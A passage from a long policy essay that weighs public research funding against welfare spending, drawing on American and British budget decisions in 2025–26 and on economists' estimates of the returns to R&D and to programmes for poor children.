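However, people also die when research is delayed. In 1952, the worst year for polio in the United States, the disease struck about 58,000 people and killed more than 3,000. Jonas Salk's vaccine became available in 1955. If it had arrived a year later, thousands more people would have caught polio, and some would have died or permanently lost the use of their legs. Private donations paid for much of that work, but delaying a publicly funded vaccine would do the same kind of harm.

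The harm from leaving present needs unmet is more certain than the harm from forgoing research. A caseworker can find a malnourished baby and knows that food will help, but nobody can tell which rejected grant would have led to a vaccine. That seems a strong reason to protect food and medical care for young children before almost anything else in either budget. The same reasoning does not protect every kind of welfare. Plenty of research could wait, however, such as a Mars probe, which can usually launch about 26 months later if it misses its date.

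### Who gains from new ideas

Sylvia Drew Ivie, a civil rights lawyer who criticised the Moon landing in 1969, told Smithsonian Magazine fifty years later that the country could have afforded both Apollo and an end to poverty. She also pointed out that Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, had one grocery store during its 1965 uprising and still had one in 2019, a problem that new technology had not solved.

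Using records of American shop purchases from 2004 to 2015, the economist Xavier Jaravel calculated that prices rose about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones (*The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, 2019). Over ten years, the gap adds up to nearly 7 percent. The number of well-off shoppers was growing, so firms developed more products for them, and competition among those products held prices down.

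Jaravel found that richer households gained more from innovation, not that poorer ones became worse off. His finding also concerns groceries and household goods that private firms developed. Publicly funded research could have quite different effects, especially in medicine and farming.

Poor people cannot always get new medicines, even in rich countries. Sofosbuvir, which the United States approved in 2013, cures most people with hepatitis C when they take it with other drugs, but its maker charged $84,000 for a standard course. Soumitri Barua and colleagues (2015) found that about three-quarters of the 42 state Medicaid programmes they examined restricted the drug to patients who already had serious liver damage.

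The price later fell in some countries. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, used locally made versions that cost its government less than $100 a course. The country began a testing campaign in 2018 that reached nearly 50 million people in seven months and referred 2.2 million for further tests and treatment. Within about five years of the drug's launch, people far poorer than most Medicaid patients were getting it free.

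Vaccines and improved crops have helped poor people on an even larger scale. A study led by the World Health Organization (2024) estimated that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since 1974, most of them young children. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin (2003) estimated that without the Green Revolution's improved crop varieties, crop prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66 percent higher. Poor families benefit most from cheap food because they spend so much of their income on it. But farmers who couldn't use the new varieties lost money when prices fell.

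These examples are strong evidence against the claim that research mainly serves the rich, but they come from research that met poor people's needs and from programmes that paid to deliver the results. A government that moved money from food aid to research in general could not count on either.

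## The case for funding both, and what budgets have done

Some people argue that a government can spend more on research without cutting help for the poor, because research takes so little of the budget. They also think that when a government cuts research or welfare, the savings rarely go to the other, although supporters of each often argue as if they would.

The sums are small enough to make funding both plausible. Campbell and colleagues model an extra $30 billion a year for civil research, which is 0.4 percent of federal spending in fiscal 2026. Congress could cover it by cutting defence spending by about 3 percent, taxing each American about $88 more, or borrowing 1.5 percent more that year.

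Some advocates go further and argue that research protects social programmes by making them cheaper. Stand Up for Science's *The Best Savings Plan for Medicare and Medicaid Is Investment in Science* cites an estimate that childhood vaccines save society $11 for every dollar spent. But only some of those savings go to the government, and they depend on vaccinating children as well as inventing the vaccines. New treatments can also raise health spending, as the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir did. The case for funding both doesn't depend on this claim, since a government can afford something that never pays for itself.

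### Limits that nobody votes on

Almost any programme is small compared with a budget of $7.4 trillion. But if Congress funded a hundred programmes at $30 billion each because each one was small, it would have to find $3 trillion. Whoever pays for research has to give up something else.

The trade-off can also happen without anyone voting to cut research. Suppose a government spends $100, of which $60 goes on pensions and health benefits that grow by 6 percent a year. If total spending grows by 4 percent, benefits take up $63.60 of next year's $104. That leaves $40.40 for everything else, including research, a rise of 1 percent. If prices rise by 3 percent, that money buys about 2 percent less than the year before. In the 1990s, *Social Change and Science Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, described the growth of benefit programmes as a threat to research for years to come.

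In *Does Science Policy Matter?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz calculated that civil research spending more than quadrupled after inflation between 1962 and 2006, while benefits were also growing. But the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) buys almost exactly what its 2006 budget did, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* by Widder (2026), who has spent a career arguing for the agency. The squeeze on research funding therefore looks more real now than when people first warned of it, though growing benefits are only one possible cause.

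### Annual votes and benefits owed by law

American budget rules put most research and most social spending in separate categories. Nearly all research money is discretionary, so Congress must approve it every year. Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and SNAP are mandatory. The law sets who qualifies and for how much, and the government pays whatever that costs until Congress changes the law. If Congress does nothing, pensions continue and rise with prices, while research agencies run out of authority to spend.

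Research therefore competes mainly with other programmes that need a yearly vote, such as schools, public health and veterans' medical care. Civil programmes of this kind make up only about 15 percent of federal spending, according to The Conversation's *Federal funding for major science agencies is at a 25-year low*.

Some federal research money competes directly with social spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* sets out a single allocation of $209.9 billion for fiscal 2027 to cover the NIH, early learning, mental health, schools, job training and other programs. The NIH takes nearly a quarter of it. Once the committee has fixed that total, another dollar for cancer research means a dollar less for something else, such as preschool for poor children. The NSF and NASA are in a different bill,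 where they compete for money with the police and the weather service, among others.

Funding for research and for other civil discretionary programmes has tended to rise and fall together. Sarewitz found that civil research had taken between 10 and 12 percent of civil discretionary spending since the mid-1970s. Nobody planned this; more than 20 committees share control of research money, every programme has defenders, and the best predictor of next year's budget is this year's. Sarewitz concluded that when research funding is tight, food aid to poor mothers and infants is usually tight too, since that programme also needs a yearly vote. He warned scientists that asking for special protection implies that other programmes deserve less, and that they could lose allies by doing so.

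### Ten years at a time

When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates its cost, commonly over ten years. For a yearly spending bill, this mostly means estimating how fast agencies will spend the money. Conventional estimates leave out effects on productivity and output by design, so research appears only as a cost. House rules call for broader "dynamic" estimates of some major bills, but Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments*, knew of no research legislation that had qualified for a dynamic estimate.

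A dynamic estimate that stopped after ten years would still leave out most of the gain. In 2018 the budget office assumed that basic research had no effect on the economy for 20 years and that applied research had none for 10. Gullo and colleagues think the evidence points to shorter lags, and the office's newer work partly supports this. Campbell and colleagues estimate that their $30 billion a year, if the government borrowed it, would add $823 billion to GDP over 30 years in present value. About an eighth of that, $102 billion, would come in the first ten years.

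The same cut-off leaves out the gains from helping small children. A two-year-old who gets Medicaid today will be twelve at the cut-off and will have paid no income tax. So the rules favour spending with quick returns more than they favour welfare over research. Congress has begun to ask for longer-term analysis. In 2025 it requested an analysis of how changes in civil research funding would affect the economy, and the estimates by Campbell and colleagues came out of that work.

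### What Congress cut in earlier deficit deals

If Congress protects benefits at the expense of research, this should be visible when it tries to reduce the deficit. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, examined the three American deficit-reduction episodes since 1978 that included spending cuts (1988, 1990 to 1998, and 2011 to 2013). For each year, they compared the fall in federal R&D as a share of GDP with the size of the spending cuts.

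On average the fall in R&D equalled 26 percent of the cuts. The year 2011 raises that average considerably, because the cuts were tiny and research bore 73 percent of them. Over all thirteen years combined, the figure is about 20 percent, still several times research's share of federal spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest this is because Congress can cut research grants quickly and with little protest, since the benefits are distant and hard to see, whereas pensioners notice a smaller cheque at once.

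But nearly all the loss was in defence research. Civil research funding grew after inflation in the first two episodes and fell only modestly, late in the third. The Cold War was also ending during the longest episode, so weapons research would probably have shrunk under any budget. These deals are poor evidence that Congress sacrifices civil science to protect benefits.

Past budgets are poor evidence that cutting welfare frees money for science. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with fixed grants to the states. Two years later it began to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from $13.6 billion to $27.0 billion by 2003. The doubling began during a brief budget surplus that came mostly from a booming economy and high tax receipts. Savings from the welfare change had contributed little to that surplus.

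### The CHIPS and Science Act

Congress can also promise research money and then not provide it. An authorisation sets out what an agency may do and how much Congress might spend on it. The agency can't spend any money until Congress passes an appropriation in a separate vote.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $60 billion, nearly two-thirds of it for incentives to build semiconductor factories. It also authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, which would have roughly doubled the agency's budget, but left later Congresses to find the money, which they didn't do. For fiscal 2026, the NSF got $8.75 billion of the $17.8 billion the act had authorised. According to Widder, Congress has authorised a doubling of the NSF's budget four times in twenty years and has never funded one.

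Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated how full funding for the NSF and two other agencies that the act covers would have affected the economy. Full funding would have cost about $33 billion more over a decade, after inflation, and would have raised output by over $40 billion in the peak year. The estimate relies on their own earlier measure of research returns and assumes that productivity responds as soon as the stock of knowledge grows.

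The money that research didn't get did not go to welfare. In 2023 Congress agreed to cap discretionary spending for two years in a deal to raise the debt limit. The caps applied to research but not to Social Security or Medicare, which are mandatory. The deal in effect put pensions ahead of research without anyone having to argue for that priority.

### Research and welfare in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the White House proposed the reverse of the earlier pattern, with deep cuts to civil research and much lighter ones to defence research. *Cuts to Federal R&D Funding Undermine U.S. National Security*, from the think tank CSIS, put the cuts at 36 percent for civil research and 43 percent for the NIH. Other calculations, using different baselines, put the NIH cut at about 40 percent. The NSF would have lost 57 percent of its funding.

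Officials did not present this as a way to help the poor. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of diminishing returns. *Science Policy without Science or Policy* (Pielke, 2025) quotes him as saying, "More money has not meant more scientific discovery." He also claimed that approvals of new drugs had stagnated or fallen since the 1990s, but they rose from roughly 30 a year in that decade to more than 45 a year in the decade to 2024. Research budgets rose faster, so his broader point has some support, though it doesn't establish how large a cut would be sensible.

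In early 2026, Congress rejected most of the cuts the White House had proposed. It gave the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than the year before, and cut the NSF by about 3 percent. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested a cut to the NSF similar to its earlier proposal, and the House and Senate committees again proposed much more funding than it had requested.

| National Science Foundation, $ billion | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
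|---|---|---|
| Authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| President's request | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| House committee | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Senate committee | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Final amount | 8.75 | Undecided |

The 2027 figures for the request and the two committees come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate would also give the NIH another $500 million, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). In early December 2026, the agencies were operating under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

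Money that Congress approves may not reach the researchers Congress meant to fund. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, reports that the NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but the agency's spending plan cut social science by 40 percent and biology by 27 percent. Congress had said that no directorate's funding should fall by more than 5 percent. By late June, the NSF had made about half as many awards as by the same point a year earlier.

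Welfare fared worse. In July 2025 Congress passed a large tax and spending act through reconciliation, which lets the Senate change taxes and mandatory programmes by a simple majority. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that over ten years the act will reduce federal spending by roughly $900 billion on Medicaid and $187 billion on SNAP, cut taxes by $4.5 trillion, and add $3.4 trillion to deficits before interest. The office expects about 10 million more people to lack health insurance by 2034. It also estimates that the poorest tenth of households will lose about $1,200 a year on average, while the richest tenth will gain about $13,600.

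Some of the Medicaid cuts come through work requirements. AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (November 2026) reported that the government had extended the timeline for these requirements by six months.

The cuts to Medicaid and SNAP come to nearly $110 billion a year, more than the whole civil research budget. Congress could have used the savings to double civil research, but the White House was trying to shrink it. The act did put some new money into research. It gave NASA about $10 billion, mostly for crewed spaceflight, paid for defence research, and let firms deduct the cost of their American research immediately. Nobody can say whether the Medicaid savings paid for spaceflight or for tax cuts. But the tax cuts were four times as large as the savings from Medicaid and food aid, so it is hard to describe the act as a transfer from welfare to science.

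The voting rules probably help explain why research fared better. Yearly spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans, who held 53 seats, needed Democratic votes to pass them. They could cut Medicaid without any Democratic votes. A benefit owed by law continues without a yearly vote, but a determined majority can cut it more easily than it can cut the NIH. Republican support for science also mattered, since the Senate committee that rejected the research cuts had a Republican majority.

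In 2025 and 2026, research and welfare came under pressure together, and neither gained from the other's losses, which fits the third position well. The idea that a rich government can easily afford both fits less well, because the borrowing behind the tax cuts will add to interest payments and leave future Congresses less room in the budget for either.

### Britain's 2025 spending review

Britain sets most departmental budgets for several years at once. In its June 2025 spending review, the government announced £86 billion for R&D over the four years to 2029–30. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* shows that £38.6 billion of this went to the agency, which is the main public funder of research. American agencies have no comparable multi-year budgets and often don't know their funding until months into the year.

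Three months before the review, the same government had announced cuts to disability and sickness benefits. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected them to save £4.8 billion a year by 2029–30. The government itself estimated that the cuts would push 250,000 more people into relative poverty. After more than 120 Labour members of parliament threatened to vote against their own government, ministers dropped the tighter rules for personal independence payment, which helps disabled people with extra costs. They kept the plan to cut a separate health top-up from £97 a week to about £50 for most new claimants.

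British budget rules make it unlikely that ministers had tried to take money from disabled people to pay scientists. The government had promised to cover day-to-day spending, which includes benefits, from taxes by 2029–30. It can borrow for investment, which includes most public research, although a separate rule limits total debt. The benefit savings were meant to help meet the rule on day-to-day spending, and the £86 billion for research stayed in place when most of those savings disappeared.

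The government still had to fill the gap they left. In November 2025 it announced tax rises worth £26 billion a year by 2029–30. It also scrapped a rule that had denied most families extra benefit for a third or later child, at a cost of about £3 billion a year. Britain ended 2025 with a larger research budget, most of its disability benefits intact and more money for poor children, and taxpayers will cover much of the cost.

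## What an extra dollar of public research earns

Whether Britain was right to protect its research budget depends on what the extra research will earn. Economists estimate this in two ways. Some compare the growth of a whole economy with everything it spends on innovation. Others study what happened to productivity, patents or drug sales after particular changes in research budgets. Most estimates are high, but they don't all measure the same thing, and nearly all are for the United States.

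### Growth divided by its cost

Suppose a country stopped all innovation for one year and then carried on exactly where it had left off. It would save a year's spending on innovation, but it would reach every later level of income a year late. In each future year, people would be poorer by one year's growth. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use this thought experiment to derive a simple ratio:

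*benefit per dollar = g ÷ (s × r)*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, *s* is the share of GDP that the country spends on innovation, and *r* is the discount rate. American income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year in the long run, and public and private R&D together have cost about 2.7 percent of GDP. At a discount rate of 5 percent, each dollar of R&D therefore returns about $13.

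That is too high if growth also needs other kinds of spending. A design for a better engine raises nobody's income until a firm builds a factory to make it. Clancy therefore adds net private investment, which has averaged 4 percent of GDP, to R&D at 2.5 percent. An economy that produces $100 then spends $6.50 in a year to make itself $1.80 a year richer for good. At 5 percent, $1.80 a year forever is worth $36 today, or about $5.50 for each dollar spent:

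*1.8% ÷ (6.5% × 5%) ≈ 5.5*

This calculation includes the cost of every failed project, which a list of famous discoveries would omit. It also leaves out sales that one firm takes from another, since those don't raise national income. But it assumes that the spending in the formula caused all the growth in income per person, though some American growth comes from foreign research, which Americans did not pay for. It also assumes that the benefits begin at once and last forever. If they all came ten years later, the estimate would fall from $5.50 to about $3.40.

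Other omissions make the estimate too low. GDP excludes the value of living longer. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that health gains in the 20th century were worth 59 to 126 percent as much as income gains. Clancy doubles the return to $11 to allow for health and other benefits outside GDP. That may be too high, because people also lived longer due to better food and sewers, which required far more than research.

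The ratio is an average over all innovation spending, public and private, compared with none at all, a choice Congress never faces. The average also seems to be falling. Using growth and spending over the previous 15 years, Clancy calculates that the return fell from nearly $8 in 1998 to about $4.25 in the most recent year, mainly because growth has slowed.

How far the next dollar falls short of the average depends partly on *β*, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the country raises its innovation spending slightly for a single year. Productivity moves a little above its old path, but the lead then shrinks if the extra discoveries have used up some of the easier ideas. If income rises in step with productivity, each extra dollar returns

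*g ÷ (s × (r + (β − 1) × g))*

When *β* is 1, this equals the Jones and Summers ratio, $5.50. When *β* is 3, roughly what Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the American economy, it is about $3.20. Even that figure assumes the extra money pays for projects as good as the existing ones.

### Tracing the effects of budget changes

American research budgets and productivity both grew quickly in the 1960s and more slowly afterwards, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Congress might spend more on research when the economy is booming, or when a promising technology is about to raise productivity anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to avoid this problem by finding budget changes Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy or expected productivity gains.

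They went through the 1947 to 2019 budgets of the five agencies that fund about 90 percent of federal R&D: the defence and energy departments, NASA, the NIH and the NSF. They found 257 large changes, which they defined as increases of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. They read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Congress had made the others for different reasons, such as putting a man on the Moon or fighting Nixon's "war on cancer". The results were nearly the same when they included all 257 changes.

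Fieldhouse and Mertens then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to estimate how productivity changed over the 15 years after a change in civil research funding. They allowed for earlier productivity, past research spending and share prices, which often rise when investors expect a new technology to pay off. For a 1 percent rise in government R&D capital, the accumulated stock of past research minus what has lost its value, productivity barely changed for several years, then rose slowly to a gain of about 0.2 percent. The gain was statistically clear between 8 and 15 years after the funding change.

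Other measures of innovation also rose, in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose by as much as 0.5 percent between three and eight years after the change. New doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1 percent after about ten years, and an index of valuable patents rose by up to 2 percent before productivity peaked. These increases make it less likely that the productivity gain is a coincidence.

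Some of the gain may not come from research itself, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and sewers after civil research budgets rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the productivity gains that other economists attribute to such building, which leaves a gain of about 0.11 percent for each 1 percent of extra R&D capital. Government R&D capital has averaged about 6 percent of GDP, so in an economy that produces $100 a year, adding 1 percent to that capital costs 6 cents and raises output by 11 cents a year.

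This is a return of about 180 percent a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates range from 140 to 210 percent, depending on the method. An earlier draft of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. They also calculate that government research accounts for a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the yearly return on public infrastructure at about 12 percent.

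They found no clear result for defence research. Productivity rose for a few years after an increase in military research and then fell back, and the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, negative or quite large. Secrecy may keep military discoveries from spreading, and more of the money goes to developing weapons than to basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The 140 to 210 percent applies to the $89 billion the government spends on civil research and can't be reliably extended to the other half of the budget.

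### How much depends on the Moon race

NASA's budget supplies most of the variation in civil research funding that Fieldhouse and Mertens used. It rose and fell by far more dollars than the budgets of the other civil agencies, especially around the Apollo programme. This matters because NASA now accounts for only about 13 percent of federal civil research spending, while the NIH accounts for half.

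When they left NASA out, the gain in productivity was about the same size and came somewhat sooner, but the estimate was much less certain. Their main method gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly return of 107 to 222 percent with NASA and 62 to 401 percent without it. In a more demanding version that estimates the effects of civil and defence research separately, they cannot rule out a return of zero when they leave NASA out. Dropping the late 1950s and early 1960s from the data also weakens the result.

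The most detailed study of the Moon programme, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025), found lasting growth in manufacturing output and employment in the counties and industries that received NASA research contracts. But it found no lasting gain in productivity from local spillovers. This doesn't contradict Fieldhouse and Mertens, because an idea from a contractor in Houston could raise productivity in Ohio, and a comparison between counties would miss it. Still, the best evidence on civil research as a whole depends heavily on this one unusual programme.

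Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that the returns they estimate are averages over the whole postwar period and may be different in future. Their estimates support the view that civil research has earned very high returns, but they are weaker evidence of what the NIH would achieve with another $1 billion in 2027.

### From a yearly rate to a benefit per dollar

Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a British evidence review, puts the gross social return on £1 of public R&D at 140 to 210 percent. This means that £1 of research produces between £1.40 and £2.10 in the first year alone, and more in later years.

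The benefits shrink over time because knowledge loses its economic value. Fieldhouse and Mertens use official American figures, which imply that government R&D capital depreciates by about 16 percent a year. At their preferred return of 171 percent, $1 of research adds $1.71 to output in the first year, $1.44 in the second and about 36 cents in the tenth. To find the present value of the whole stream, they divide the yearly return by the discount rate plus the depreciation rate:

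*1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ $7.43*

Their other estimates range from $6.09 to $9.13, and the Congressional Budget Office calculated a similar $7.60 in 2025. All of these use a discount rate of 7 percent. At 2 percent, the $7.43 estimate would rise to $9.50.

Yearly rates can also mislead because they don't show how long the benefits last. Jones and Summers calculate a yearly return of 67 percent on all R&D, well below 171 percent, but in their calculation the gain never wears off, because each generation of ideas builds on the last. At a discount rate of 7 percent, 67 cents a year forever is worth about $9.50, more than the $7.43 from Fieldhouse and Mertens.

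The $7.43 estimate also depends on the assumption that research starts to raise output as soon as it is done. Fieldhouse and Mertens defend this assumption on the grounds that R&D capital and productivity followed similar paths in their data. But basic research usually takes much longer to have an effect, and a delay of just five years would reduce the estimate to about $5.30.

### Firms, patents and the weakest grants

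In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024), Arnaud Dyèvre matched the accounts of American listed companies to patents and measured how firms responded to changes in publicly funded research close to their own technologies. To identify cause and effect, he relied partly on the luck of which examiner handled a patent application, since some approve far more than others. He found that spillovers from public research were two to three times as large as those from private research.

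Dyèvre also estimated that falling public research spending explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute between a fifth and a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to the same cause, a close result given how different the methods are. According to Clancy, Dyèvre found that 1 percent more government R&D raised productivity at listed companies by 0.025 percent after five years. If the whole economy had responded the same way, spending about $2 billion more in 2022 would have gained $6.5 billion a year. The whole economy probably would not have responded that way, because listed companies are larger and use more technology than most businesses.

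Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, presents both studies as a middle course between whole-economy calculations, which can't separate public from private research, and studies of single programmes, which may not be typical. The best-known study of a single programme, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019) by Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues, examines the NIH. The agency's rigid rules for ranking grant applications sometimes give one research area more money than another with equally good proposals. Using these differences, Azoulay and his colleagues found that an extra $10 million for an area led drug and biotechnology companies to obtain about 2.3 more patents.

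Clancy translates this into $2 to $3 in sales of new drugs for every extra dollar from the NIH. Sales are a poor measure of benefit. Some of them are a return on the money companies themselves spend developing drugs. But a patient whose life a drug saves gains far more than its price, and the figure leaves out discoveries that nobody patents.

The route from a grant to a drug is usually indirect. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2017 study of NIH grants which found that only about 7 percent led directly to a patent within 15 years. But about a third produced research that a later patent cited, often one held by another organisation, so counting only the grants' own patents would miss most of their influence.

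Several studies look at the projects that a slightly smaller budget would have excluded. Clancy estimates that the next dollar returns between $3.14 and $5.12 by reducing the $5.50 average by 7 to 43 percent, the shortfall in publication results among the extra NIH grants from the 2009 stimulus. This assumes that a project with 20 percent fewer publications also yields 20 percent less economic benefit, which nobody has established. If rare large successes produce most of the benefit, the number of papers may be a poor measure of it.

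European evidence gives a similar range. Researchers compared small firms that narrowly won a public research grant with firms that narrowly missed one. A grant of €1.6 million created about €2 million in value for the winning firm, judging by its patents. But firms keep only part of the value their research creates. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) found that small firms with grants from the US Department of Energy kept between 25 and 50 percent. If the same is true in Europe, the grants returned between €2.50 and €5 for every euro.

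Grants with poor review scores can still lead to valuable research, partly because reviewers are not very good at predicting which research will matter. In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy and two colleagues identified the NIH grants with the worst scores, which the agency would probably have rejected if it had been 40 percent smaller. More than half of the drugs they examined, all approved since 2000, had patents that cited research from these grants. A citation does not prove that a drug depended on the research, and another funder might have paid for that research. But the result makes it hard to argue that Congress could cut the bottom 40 percent of grants and lose little.

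### Whether public research displaces private research

Some critics think these returns are an illusion, because private money would have paid for much of the research anyway. Terence Kealey supports his crowding-out argument by pointing out that American growth was no slower before 1940, when the federal government funded little research. The British science writer Matt Ridley argued similarly in *The Myth of Basic Science* (2015) that technology mostly grows out of earlier technology, with science often following behind, and that firms and charities would have funded more science if governments had not funded it. Ridley cited a 2003 OECD study which found that private R&D was associated with faster growth in rich countries but public R&D was not.

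The argument is strongest in the short run, when the number of trained scientists is almost fixed. If the government doubled research grants tomorrow, universities and firms would compete for the same people, and much of the money would go to higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that federal research spending raised scientists' salaries. He estimated that studies which ignored this might overstate the effects of the spending by 30 to 50 percent.

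Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private R&D capital rose by up to 20 cents for every extra federal dollar of civil research. Kealey and Ridley's argument implies that it should have fallen. The private increase was small, but total research clearly grew. Fieldhouse and Mertens's productivity figures cover the whole business sector, so if public laboratories had seriously harmed firms by taking their best scientists, the harm would have shown up as lower productivity.

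The evidence on defence is more mixed. Private R&D capital rose by up to 85 cents per dollar of extra American defence research after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below its old path. Military research may therefore displace some private R&D in the long run. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025) found no sign of this across several OECD countries, where defence research led firms to spend more of their own money on R&D. The resulting productivity gains were small.

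Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when federal funding for particular fields fell sharply at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Private money replaced some of what researchers lost, as Kealey would expect, but it paid for different work. The researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies. They produced more patents, but other inventors cited those patents less often. Firms seem to have paid for research that they could own, and less new knowledge became public.

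The OECD finding that Ridley cites is weaker evidence than these studies. It is a correlation across a small number of countries, and it combines defence and civil research. If defence research has little effect on business productivity and civil research has a large one, combining them could easily hide the benefit of civil research.

This evidence does not rule out Kealey's broader claim that private funders would have built a different and perhaps better system of science if governments had stayed out of it after 1940. Economists can measure what happens when Congress changes a budget by 5 percent, but no rich country has recently gone without public research. For a government deciding whether to spend slightly more or less, the measured effects matter more, and they give little support to the idea that public civil research displaces private research.

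### Why the estimates still differ

The table puts the main estimates in dollars of benefit per dollar spent.

| Source | What it measures | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers | Average for all American R&D | $13 |
| Clancy | Average, including the cost of private investment | $5.50 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Changes in federal civil research | $6.09–$9.13 |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Drug sales from extra NIH funding | $2–$3 |
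| Studies of small-firm grants | Value to the firm and to others | $2.50–$5 |

The estimates differ partly because the first two use a discount rate of 5 percent, while Fieldhouse and Mertens use 7 percent. At 7 percent, the $13 would be about $9.50 and the $5.50 about $4. Other differences come from what economists count. Counting health gains can double a return, while treating private investment as part of the cost can halve it. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, one would expect such choices to produce about the range in Innovation Growth Lab's review, which is £5 to £20 for each £1.

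The return also depends on whether benefits abroad are counted. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) studied how productivity in 69 other countries responded to changes in American research budgets between 1980 and 2019. They found large gains about 12 years later, mostly from civil research and mostly in countries outside the OECD, many of them poor or middle-income. They roughly estimate that the worldwide return is about twice the American one. An official who cares only about American taxpayers would ignore about half the benefit, but someone who wants to help the world's poor might consider the gains abroad one of the best reasons to fund research. Higher productivity in a poor country does not always benefit its poorest people, however.

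Mohsin's research agenda for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes other weaknesses in the evidence. Economists mostly study what they can easily count, such as profits, patents, publications and a few health outcomes. They know much less about how the gains from research are split between rich and poor. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing research with welfare, because a $5 return that goes mostly to well-off people may do less good than $2 for people who are short of food.

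Mohsin also thinks that researchers and the people who set budgets are poorly connected. A congressional committee may want to know whether one programme deserves more money than another, but economists have mostly estimated returns for research as a whole. The agenda, which grew out of a February 2026 workshop, lists eleven questions for future work, including what governments can learn from failed programmes, which they have less reason to publicise than successful ones.

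Economists sometimes call the size of the return on R&D "the Griliches question", after Zvi Griliches, who began estimating it in the 1950s. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) aims to narrow the range of answers through its *Pop-Up Journal*. The organisers accept that the answer may depend on context, in which case no single figure would apply to a physics laboratory, a cancer trial and a grant to a small firm. They scheduled a meeting in Washington for October 2, 2026 to present new studies and launch the journal. In NBER's *The Rate of Return to R&D Investments*, they invited papers on how returns differ between agencies, between basic research and development, and between public and private funding. They also wanted better measures of how long discoveries take to reach the market and how quickly they become obsolete.

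The project's funders include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation where Clancy runs a fund for innovation and growth. This gives him an interest in the subject, although his estimates for the next dollar are lower than those of Fieldhouse and Mertens. Clancy said in a lecture that economists can say the return is high, or at least greater than one, but can't be much more specific (Gerard 2026, *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*). The journal will run for five years, during which Congress will have to pass several more research budgets.

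## What an extra dollar of social spending earns

Some social spending also pays off decades later. A child who gets treatment for asthma may miss less school, then earn more and pay more tax as an adult. Economists have traced such effects by linking past changes in American welfare programmes to tax and census records. They find high returns on several programmes for poor children and much lower returns on most programmes for adults.

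### Benefits divided by net cost

To compare programmes, economists use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

*MVPF = what recipients would pay for a policy ÷ its net cost to the government*

The net cost is the original spending, minus any extra tax revenue and government savings that result, plus any tax revenue lost. If the government gives someone $1 and they change nothing about how they live, the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is 1.

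Suppose a government spends $1,000 on health care for a poor child, who then earns $2,000 more over a lifetime, in present value. If taxes take 20 percent of that, the government recovers $400, so its net cost is $600. The child keeps the other $1,600 and should be willing to pay that much for the care. The MVPF is $1,600 divided by $600, or about 2.7.

If the child's earnings rose by $6,000 instead, the government would collect $1,200 in tax and end up $200 ahead. Dividing by a negative cost would give a meaningless number, so economists call the MVPF of such a policy infinite. This means only that the policy repays its cost, and the child's gain is still $4,800. A very high finite MVPF doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain either. If earnings rose by $4,900, the net cost would be just $20 and the MVPF would be 196, but the child would gain $3,920, less than in the infinite case.

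### A comparison of 133 policies

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated the MVPF of 133 American policy changes from the past half-century, including preschools, university grants, health insurance, cash benefits and tax cuts. They took the effects from existing studies that used experiments or close substitutes, such as comparing people just above and below an eligibility cut-off. Many of those studies followed children only into their twenties or thirties, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser usually assumed that the percentage gain in earnings would last until age 65. They discounted future sums at 3 percent a year.

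The table gives some of their results. Supplemental Security Income is a cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled.

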